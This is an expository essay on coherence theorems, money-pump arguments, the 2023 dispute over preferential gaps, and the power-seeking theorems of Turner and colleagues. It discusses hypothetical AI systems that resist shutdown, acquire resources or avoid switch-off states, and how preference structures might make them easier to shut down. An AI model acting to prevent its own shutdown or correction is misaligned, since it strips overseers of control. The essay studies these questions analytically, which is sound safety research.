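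Both results concern beliefs, not preferences among outcomes. An agent whose credences obey the laws of probability can still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. The results are also only part of the arguments in which they appear. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides Dutch book arguments into three premises, only one of which is a theorem. A philosopher who concludes that credences *ought* to obey the laws of probability needs another premise that connects guaranteed losses with irrationality.

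Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, derives the rules of probability without assumptions about betting. Its main hypothesis is that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. The theorem assumes nothing about preferences, so it cannot show that an agent maximises anything.

### Wald's complete class theorem

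The statistician Abraham Wald's theorem is the closest of the seven to the popular version. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the season will be wet or dry. The payoffs are:

| Crop | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 |
| Beans | 4 | 4 |

Neither rice nor millet dominates beans, since each does worse than beans in one kind of season. But the farmer could toss a coin, planting rice on heads and millet on tails. The expected payoff is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 in either kind of season, so the coin toss dominates beans.

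Let p be the farmer's probability of a wet season. Rice has an expected payoff of 10p, millet 10(1 − p) and beans 4. Rice is worth at least 5 when p is at least one half, and millet is worth more than 5 otherwise, so beans are never the best choice. If beans paid 6 in both seasons, no mixture would dominate them, and they would be best for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. Wald's theorem generalizes this example by showing that the undominated choices are exactly those that are best for some assignment of probabilities above zero.

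The probabilities have to be above zero because otherwise an option can tie with one that dominates it. For example, an improved variety that pays 10 in a wet season and 3 in a dry one dominates rice that also pays 10 in a wet season but less than 3 in a dry one. A farmer who is certain of rain would still regard the rice as no worse.

The theorem also assumes that the farmer can choose at random, by tossing the coin. Otherwise nothing would dominate beans, yet no probabilities would make them the best choice, so the theorem would be false. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, and Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, both state the theorem without mentioning random choice, though Rougier introduces it during the proof. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, another set of lecture notes, includes it in the definition of a decision rule, where a reader could easily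 miss it.

The theorem also does not justify replacing a dominated choice with just any undominated one. Rice is undominated, but a farmer who switched from beans to rice would be worse off in a dry season. Rougier makes this point about statisticians, who sometimes keep using a method they know is dominated because they do not know which method dominates it.

### What the payoff numbers assume

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1949) takes the loss from each decision in each state as given. The farmer's payoffs are also given, and they already carry assumptions about the farmer's preferences. Outcomes can be scored so that better ones get higher numbers only if the preferences are ordered the way numbers are. They must be complete, meaning that of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. They must also be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is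 at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. For a finite set of options, these two properties are also sufficient for such a scoring to exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Those properties can fail. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If the farmer's crops had effects like these, and she neither ranked one effect above the other nor regarded them as equal, she could not write a single number in each cell of the table, so Wald's theorem would not apply to her. The online essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* accordingly objects that the complete class theorem starts by assuming a utility function.

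The calculation also treats an even chance of 10 or 0 as worth 5. If the numbers were sacks of grain and the farmer would starve on fewer than three, beans would be the sensible crop. So the numbers have to be utilities, and the farmer has to rank gambles within each kind of season by their expected utility, which by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires all four axioms. Wald's theorem therefore assumes an agent that already maximises expected utility when it knows the probabilities. It adds that when the agent does not know them, its undominated choices are those that fit some set of probabilities.

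### Money-pump arguments

A representation theorem shows that an agent which cannot be described as maximising expected utility violates at least one axiom. Concluding that the violation makes the agent liable to lose something requires a further argument. Philosophers have tried to supply one with *money pumps*, series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

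*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a candidate for a university job in 1955. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the first job is more prestigious. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is large. Starting from the full professorship, the dean charges her $20 for each swap to a job she prefers. After three swaps she has her original offer again and is $60 poorer.

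Gustafsson does not find this version convincing, because a candidate who knew what was coming could stop partway. In a better version, the dean asks for the money at the start, offering to let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she refuses that, for the assistant post. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post over the full professorship. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. So the first offer is effectively a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. She pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

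This reasoning requires premises besides her preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists several, including that the agent knows all the offers in advance, that it would pay at least a small amount to get what it prefers, and that only the options still open to it should affect its choice. The book defends these premises at length, but someone can reject one without making a mathematical mistake, which is the main difference between a money-pump argument and a theorem.

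The money-pump arguments for the four axioms also depend on one another. Gustafsson's argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, the argument for Independence assumes both, and the argument for Continuity assumes the other three and is only "almost" a money pump. All three therefore depend on the separate argument for Completeness, which became the main subject of the 2023 dispute. The arguments aim to show what rationality requires, so predicting that an AI system will satisfy the axioms takes a further premise about how people build and train such systems.

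### Describing an agent and explaining how it works

An agent "can be represented as maximising expected utility" if its preferences fit a certain pattern, whatever process produces them. A farmer who plants whatever her grandmother would have planted may choose exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would without ever thinking about probabilities.

A program can also compute expected utilities without having preferences that can be represented as maximising expected utility. For example, one might compute the expected utility of every option but treat differences smaller than 0.01 as ties. Given options worth 0, 0.006 and 0.012, it would be indifferent between the first and second, and between the second and third, but would prefer the third to the first. These preferences violate Transitivity, which any such representation requires.

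How informative the description is depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. The people in Allais's example fit expected utility theory after all if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that enough distinctions of this kind can make any preferences fit, in which case the theory rules nothing out. Anyone using the theory to predict behaviour therefore needs to say in advance which differences between outcomes count.

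The axioms also leave open what an agent values. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It assigns every outcome the same utility and has no reason to do anything. (Savage's requirement that the agent care about something excludes it.) Another agent could give low utility to every outcome in which it has lied, since a description of an outcome can include how it came about. A third could want to turn the planet into paperclips. All three can satisfy the axioms, so anyone who argues that an expected-utility maximiser will be dangerous needs separate evidence about what it values and what it can do.

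## The 2023 dispute over coherence theorems

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked an argument that writers on AI risk had been using for about fifteen years. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
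3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility.

Writers who use the argument usually add that such an AI would acquire resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. Critics had already challenged the argument in other ways, but Thornley challenged its first premise. He examined the seven results that people call coherence theorems and found that none supports that premise, because none derives Completeness from the avoidance of loss.

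This shows that writers cited the wrong theorems, but someone might still prove the first premise. To show that the premise is false, Thornley needed an example of an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility but never pursues a dominated strategy. He looked for one among agents that violate Completeness.

### Preferential gaps

Suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, she finds them exactly as good as each other, so adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, she has a *preferential gap*, which is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options is slightly improved.

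Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Having to choose between two options doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because a person with a gap can choose by tossing a coin, just as an indifferent person can. Their behavior differs only when someone slightly improves one of the options, since the indifferent person will then prefer it and the person with a gap may not.

No utility function fits the collector's preferences. If the egg and the album had different utilities, she would prefer one of them. If they had the same utility, she would prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, because she prefers more money to less.

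A set of utility functions can describe her preferences if she prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. One function might give the egg 10 and the album 5, and another might give the egg 5 and the album 10, with each dollar adding 0.01 in both. A commenter on Thornley's post conjectured that an agent with gaps behaves as if it picked one of its utility functions at random and maximised it. Thornley thought this sounded right and pointed to a published theorem that roughly matches it.

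### The money pump for Completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for Completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson's book discusses it. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar less A−. The collector starts with A. A dealer offers her B for it, and she may accept because she has no preference between them. He then offers to return the egg in exchange for B and a dollar. She may accept again because she has no preference between B and A− either. She now has A−, although she strictly prefers A and could have kept it by refusing both trades.

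This pump is *non-forcing*, meaning that the collector's preferences permit her to make each trade but also to refuse it. Refusing either one would save her the dollar. In the earlier case of the dean and the job candidate, the candidate's preferences settled what she would do at each step.

Thornley proposed that such agents follow a policy of never choosing an option if they have already turned down one they strictly prefer to it. Once the collector has given up the egg, the policy forbids her to take the egg with a dollar less (A−), so she keeps the album. She does not prefer A− to the album, so she loses nothing by her own standards.

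Thornley's argument that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences relies on three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could require it to act against its preferences only if the agent preferred B to C but the policy forbade B for being worse than A. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both later options were worse than A and taken A in the first place.

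Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and a prominent user of coherence arguments, objected in the comments that an agent can also be dominated by passing up free money. Suppose the dealer offers the album for the collector's egg, and will then offer the egg plus a dollar for the album. If the collector declines the first trade, she ends up with the egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar. Thornley used a case like this against a rival policy, suggested by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, of trading only for something strictly preferred. Thornley's policy, as worded, doesn't prevent the loss either, because a collector who declines the first offer has not previously turned down anything better than the egg.

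The hole is easy to repair. In later comments, Thornley discusses *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent can first discard every plan whose outcome is strictly worse than another available plan's, then carry out one of those that remain. This avoids both losses and never requires the agent to act against a strict preference. If a strictly better outcome were still reachable at a later step, a plan leading to it would have been available at the start, and the agent would have discarded the plan it is following. The agent still has to know the offers in advance, and its strict preferences must not run in a circle, since a circle could make it discard every plan.

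Another commenter found a problem with how Thornley's policy handles uncertainty. Suppose the collector turns down $10 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and someone offers her $9 for it as a souvenir. The policy forbids her either to take the $9 or to keep the ticket, because she earlier turned down $10. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new in the meantime.

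Gustafsson also has a *forcing* pump for Completeness, in which the agent's preferences are supposed to compel the loss. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, so taking A− instead of B cannot be irrational once A is unavailable. But giving up A and ending with A− is an irrational sequence, and Gustafsson holds that any irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice. The irrational choice must then have been the first one, giving up A. He derives a general requirement to keep A in such situations and uses it to construct the forcing pump.

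Thornley answered that Gustafsson's claim is about rationality, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. The prediction needs a different premise, that an advanced AI's choices will not *in fact* depend on options it has passed up. An AI that sticks to a plan is a counterexample to that premise, and a developer could build one even if Gustafsson is right about rationality. Philosophers have not settled whether he is.

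### Would a capable AI have gaps?

Some critics thought Completeness a reasonable thing to expect of a capable AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called Thornley's case against it very weak. He asked for a concrete situation, one that did not seem very dumb, in which a powerful and economically useful system would have incomplete preferences. Another commenter replied with three:

- Working out a complete set of preferences might cost too much computation.
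- A system that learns to imitate human values might also learn their gaps.
- Engineers might train a system to take a default action whenever its situation differs too much from its training.

Another critic expected an advanced AI to think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which it valued more, at least when the stakes were high. This is plausible if the AI is uncertain about its own values, but less so if there is no further fact about them to discover.

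Thornley cares about preferential gaps mainly because they might make an AI easier to shut down. Suppose an AI prefers one outcome of its work, A+, to another, A. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between shutdown and at most one of them. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, it prefers A+ to shutdown and has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A+, it prefers shutdown to A and has a reason to bring shutdown about. An AI with a preferential gap can lack a preference in both comparisons. Thornley argues that coherence arguments led MIRI to consider only agents with complete preferences, and that this is why it failed to find a design for an AI that would accept shutdown. If he is right, the overstated summary led researchers to rule out a possible safety measure.

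Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem. He would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny per trade until it was back where it began. If the agent had a preferential gap between two options, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete such a cycle. He argued that this established Completeness and Transitivity, and that Wald's theorem would supply the rest of the proof. Thornley replied that the penny charges rule out only cycles, and that an agent without cycles could still violate Transitivity by preferring A to B and B to C but having a gap between A and C. He also argued that an agent with a suitable policy would refuse the swaps that completed a money pump.

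Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which also escapes the theorem because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. Yudkowsky still wanted to see specific choices that were incoherent but not dominated.

The collector can make choices that no utility function fits. One day she is offered the egg or the album, and she takes the album. On another day she is offered the album or the egg minus a dollar, and she takes the egg. On a third day she is offered the egg with or without the loss of a dollar, and she keeps the dollar. A utility function that fit these choices would have to rank the album at least as high as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as high as the album. That is impossible, because she strictly prefers the egg without the loss. Yet on each day she gets something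 no worse, by her own preferences, than what she turned down. If the offers come in sequence and she can see them coming, her plan keeps her from ending up with the egg minus a dollar when she could have kept both the egg and the dollar.

Several commenters suspected that such an agent would look complete to an observer once it had made enough choices to fix its policy. Thornley conceded that this could happen after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, which might take a very long time, but the policy still allows behaviour that Completeness forbids. For example, the collector can swap the egg for the album, swap back, and then refuse to trade the egg for the album plus a dollar. If her preferences were complete, the first two trades would show that she was indifferent between the egg and the album, so she would accept the album plus a dollar.

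### Which conditions a summary has to state

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. It concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, where a negative price means that someone would have to pay it to move. Suppose nobody can profit by leading the agent through a series of moves back to the world it started in. Then if it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise, someone could profit from those three moves. For example, if it would pay $2 for the first move and $3 for the second, it must demand at least $5 for the third.

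Shah himself pointed out that the theorem assumes Completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The assumption is part of a definition, just as the assumption of independent birthdays is part of the definition of "a group of *n* people". Because of the collector's gap, no single price captures how she compares the egg with the album. Thornley accepted the result as a theorem but noted that it rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent could satisfy it and still violate Independence, in which case the agent could not be represented as maximising expected utility.

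Shah's larger objection was that any English description of a theorem leaves out some of its hypotheses, so a missing hypothesis is not by itself an error. He thought a writer needs to convey the conclusion, any hypotheses the reader may not accept, and any features of the definitions that limit where the theorem applies. What that includes depends on the audience. He would have been more sympathetic if Thornley had simply urged researchers to highlight Completeness. He himself advised highlighting, or arguing for, the assumption that the AI has goals or preferences at all.

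The usual summaries of coherence theorems leave out Completeness, the assumption that, given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Readers may well reject this assumption, since people seem to violate it and economists have studied preferences without it for decades. It also limits where Wald's theorem applies, because the theorem doesn't cover agents with gaps in their preferences. A mathematician could omit it when addressing colleagues who work only with complete preferences, but a writer predicting the behaviour of machines that nobody has built needs to state it.

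Shah offered a corrected version of the first premise, that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley accepted this as a description of a theorem. But it still slightly overstates the result, because Wald's theorem also requires numbers that already reflect how the agent ranks gambles. As in the earlier example, a farmer can rank all her options, prefer a steady harvest to a gamble in a way that no utility function captures, and lose nothing by her own standards when she plants beans.

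### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah had made a different objection in 2018. Any sequence of actions maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to performing exactly those actions and 0 to everything else, so even a system that twitches at random maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's reasoning as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue more complex than Shah had suggested.

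This objection is compatible with Thornley's because the two rest on different assumptions about what an agent's preferences can be about. Thornley replied to a related point with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but it may have got exactly what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of trades. As in Allais's example, the answer depends on which differences between outcomes count. If preferences can be about anything, including the agent's own actions, then every agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. No agent fits the first premise's description, so the premise is trivially true and the conclusion predicts nothing. If preferences are about something narrower, such as flavours or eggs, the conclusion has content, but the collector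 is a counterexample to the premise.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth proved a nontrivial result about an agent that moves between states. The agent's actions fully determine where it goes, and only its final state has any value. Wentworth showed that some policies are optimal only if all final states have equal value. For example, a robot might be able to move from any room to any other at every step but always stay where it is. For this behaviour to be optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could reach the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because the robot stays there when it could reach the kitchen. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good.

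The theorem depends on the robot earning no rewards along the way. If it could earn enough for each step, any policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards, as Shah had said. Wentworth concludes that coherence is a real constraint when an agent is trying to affect things distant from its present actions. He adds that Shah knew the 2018 objection was misleading in isolation and had used it to make another point. The theorem involves no trades or adversaries, so the objection that nobody will run a money pump on an AI does not apply to it. Wentworth's main caveat is that the theorem involves no uncertainty, and his proof does not carry over to an agent that is unsure what state it is in.

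Wentworth's theorem does not establish the first premise of the argument that Thornley attacked. The collector's three choices fit the theorem's setting if each day is a separate starting point and the final states are what she takes home. Her choices are optimal only if all three outcomes have equal value, yet none of them was a loss to her. Wentworth would reply that coherence concerns the preferences an agent's choices reveal, and that the collector's run in a circle. That is a legitimate use of the word, but it leaves open whether such an agent will ever waste anything. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also asked why we should expect a superintelligence to be a maximiser of the restricted kind. The commenter complained that defenders switch between a harmless claim about representation and a frightening one about the system's internals.

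### Work since the dispute

Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that preferential gaps would make agents play strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen presented theorems to the contrary in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The debate then moved to *trammelling*, the worry that an agent which keeps its choices consistent will fill in its own gaps and behave as if its preferences were complete. A commenter on the paper objected that Petersen's proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the first step. Thornley's shutdown proposal works only if the gaps keep affecting what the AI does, so an agent can avoid every dominated strategy and still not be safe to switch off.

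Philosophers are also still working out what rationality requires of agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one box and the album in the other, you don't know which is where, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Each box gives you an even chance of the egg or the album, but the left box also gives you a dollar either way, which seems to favour it. Yet however the coin landed, you would have no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should prefer the left box because it offers the better chances. If they are right, an agent can violate Completeness and still face substantial constraints on how it gambles.

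Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) is the most thorough examination of the whole argument. Bales divides the argument differently from Thornley, into three premises, and rejects all of them: that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be led through trades to a guaranteed loss, that advanced AI will avoid such losses, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does.

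The first fails because of Continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but the agent is not guaranteed to lose anything, since it gets a lower risk for its penny. Bales disagrees with Thornley about Completeness and suspects that the money pump succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, although he does not argue for this at length.

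Bales disputes the second premise by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of being immune to money pumps. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when no director's own preferences are cyclic, yet these companies survive fierce competition. An AI gains nothing from immunity to trades that nobody will offer, and people who want to take advantage of it can lie to it instead. Immunity also takes computation that the AI's developers could use for something more useful, such as improving its understanding of financial markets. These considerations are hard to quantify, and Bales presents his conclusion only as plausible. He thinks it is more defensible to claim that pressure for competence will push AI towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations it often meets. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force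 for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended a weaker argument of this general kind.

His third objection is the one Shah made in 2018. Bales proposes narrowing down the utility functions that an AI might plausibly have, perhaps by studying current systems. According to the survey of earlier work in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that some have unappealing goals. Other researchers found that language models misapply the rule for updating probabilities but improve dramatically with training. So the third step of the argument may turn out to be roughly true of some AI systems. The evidence for it would then come from measurements of those systems, and could change depending on how developers train them.

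### Is the title an overstated summary?

"There are no coherence theorems" is true under the definition in the post's second sentence. A coherence theorem in that sense would establish that every agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A collector who plans ahead cannot be represented that way, yet never pursues a dominated strategy. One commenter complained that Thornley had shown only that nobody *had* proved the claim, but the collector is a counterexample, so nobody can prove it.

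A reader who sees the title without the definition may conclude that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is false or has nothing to do with coherence. Habryka called the title straightforwardly wrong and compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions sometimes fail. Other commenters preferred a looser definition that Yudkowsky had used. Under that definition, a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. Shah's small theorem and Wentworth's toy theorem both meet this definition.

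Thornley replied that a full statement would have been too long for a title, and that his definition followed common usage. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained such ideas, comes close to supporting his claim about usage. It says the typical theorem shows that an agent must be executing dominated strategies if its behaviour fits no consistent preference ordering. His definition was fair to the argument he was attacking, but the title fails Shah's test for anyone who sees only the title. "No theorem shows that avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility" would have been longer but hard to misread.

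The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggests. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd. He and Thornley also agreed that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone. Habryka thought arguing against Completeness was worthwhile, and objected mainly to the charge that everyone who had cited coherence theorems had made a mistake.

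Thornley made concessions too. He had become less confident that advanced AI would know beforehand what trades it would face, and without that assumption there may be reason to expect its preferences to be transitive. He also allowed that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He most wanted to resist the claim that an AI built with preferential gaps would later have to drop them to avoid being exploited.

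## What the power-seeking theorems prove

An AI that maximised expected utility perfectly could have any goal, including being switched off. Writers who predict that it would resist shutdown usually rely on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Stephen Omohundro argued for this informally in 2008, as did Nick Bostrom in 2012. The power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove versions of it.

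The best known of these theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which first circulated in 2019 and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Turner, Smith and colleagues held an environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions are optimal most often. They proved that, if the environment has certain symmetries, an action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often as one that keeps fewer.

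### Counting visits

The environment is a *finite Markov decision process*. It has finitely many states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A *discount rate*, written γ, determines how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 1/2 each step of delay halves a reward's value.

The paper's main example resembles a robot at a junction. The robot can switch itself off for good or enter a room on the left or right, and it can never return to the junction. Each room has a doorway and two spots. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one, because the other sends it back at the next step.

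A *visit distribution* lists how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. With γ = 1/2, a robot that switches itself off immediately has one visit to the junction and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 visit to the off state. A robot that goes right and settles at a spot has one visit to the junction and half a visit each to the doorway and the spot. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits to each state times that state's reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there that could affect its total reward.

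### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well an agent could do over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward of the agent's starting state s, and V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot influence. The discount weights on the remaining visits add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per visit.

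Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. A robot in the off state collects the same reward forever, and the average of one draw is 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. A robot at a spot in the right-hand room can move to whichever of the two spots has the higher reward and stay there, so the spot's POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. At the spot in the left-hand room where the robot can stay, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ = 1/2. This is lower than 2/3 because, when the other spot has the higher reward, the robot can be there only every second step.

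These values depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the off state were the only state that gave any reward, it would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on choosing one distribution of rewards, so they compared each distribution with its rearrangements.

### Orbits and "most"

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions that result from rearranging which states get which rewards. A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions that result from relabelling the states in the same way.

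In the theorems, one quantity is at least as large as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first quantity larger as make it smaller. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because an even split counts. For example, a reward function that gives the same reward in every state is alone in its orbit and makes every policy equally good, so it satisfies the definition with zero members on each side.

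A set of visit distributions A *contains a copy* of a set B if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of B into a member of A. In the robot's environment, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left. The paper has three main results.

- **Proposition 6.9.** At some state, the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action b. If the agent can never return to that state after b, then for most bounded distributions of rewards, a leads on average to at least as much POWER as b. If the agent can enter the regions beyond a and b only by taking those actions (or equivalent ones) at that state, then for most distributions a is at least as likely as b to be optimal. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate.
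- **Theorem 6.13.** The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards on the way to its final behaviour do not matter. Take two sets of long-run patterns, each recording the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. No state that appears in either set may appear in any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then for most distributions, ending in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending in the smaller.
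- **Corollary 6.14.** The agent again maximises long-run average reward, and there are at least two states that it can reach with certainty and stay in forever. For any one of them, ending up elsewhere is, for most distributions, at least as likely to be optimal as staying there.

Each result also gives a condition under which the reverse comparison fails, which rules out a permanent tie. The corollary's condition is met if the agent can stay in a third state.

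The proofs depend on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the ones that favour left cannot outnumber the ones that favour right.

The corollary applies to shutdown when the model represents it as a state the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where a ghost on the left is about to catch the player, who could reach thousands of other endings by moving in other directions. For most reward functions over the game's states, an agent that maximises average reward avoids the ghost. Most of those reward functions are nothing like the game's score.

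An action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. The paper's appendix describes an environment with independent, uniformly distributed rewards where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The first action opens up more possibilities but is a detour for most reward functions, so it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the second.

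### A small count

Suppose a robot can end up in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen, or in the hall. It stays in whichever state it reaches. These states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward.

| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
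| 2 | 1 | 3 | Hall |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Hall |

Shutdown is best in two of the six orders. With 100 end states and 100 different rewards, shutdown is best in 1% of orders, and the same is true of each of the other 99 end states. Shutdown is usually not best because it is compared with all the other end states together.

A robot with 100 end states would have a 99% chance of avoiding shutdown if training were equally likely to produce every order, but training can favor some orders over others, which changes the probability. Suppose the developers of the three-state robot want it to switch itself off when it finishes work, and their training gives the off state the highest reward 95% of the time. Each of the top two rows in the table might then have a probability of 47.5%, and each of the other four 1.25%. The robot would shut itself down with a probability of 95%, even though shutdown is best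 in only two of the six orders.

The theorem holds for these developers as well. The orbit of their distribution has three members: the original, one that swaps the off state with the kitchen, and one that swaps it with the hall. Shutdown is 95% likely to be best in the original and 2.5% likely in each of the other two, so staying on is more likely to be best in most members of the orbit. But the developers' robots come from the original, where shutdown is usually best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count weights every rearrangement equally, although some may be more likely than others.

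The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, and the theorem then favours going there. If the robot had three off states that differed only in the colour of a light, there would be five end states, and an off state would be best in three fifths of all orders.

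### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Trained systems rarely follow optimal policies in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if one fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. At least as many settings in every orbit then favour B as favour A.

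A stronger version of the theorem applies when, for each orbit, n rearrangements turn settings favouring A into permitted settings favouring B, and no two rearrangements ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings in the orbit favour B as favour A. In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (death, a cherry and an apple), n is 2, which gives the same four-to-two split as the robot's table. With 100 endings, n is 99.

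Many procedures that are far from optimal meet the condition. One that picks an ending at random meets it trivially, because Pac-Man survives two thirds of the time whatever the setting. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking a random ending to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to moving at random, which is like turning the steering wheel randomly. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because that procedure is not retargetable.

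Whether a real training process is retargetable depends partly on how capable it is. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects treasure in a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing such games, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't retarget it towards the other rooms. Algorithms that explore better can find treasure in those rooms and learn to collect it. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, but they label this as speculation.

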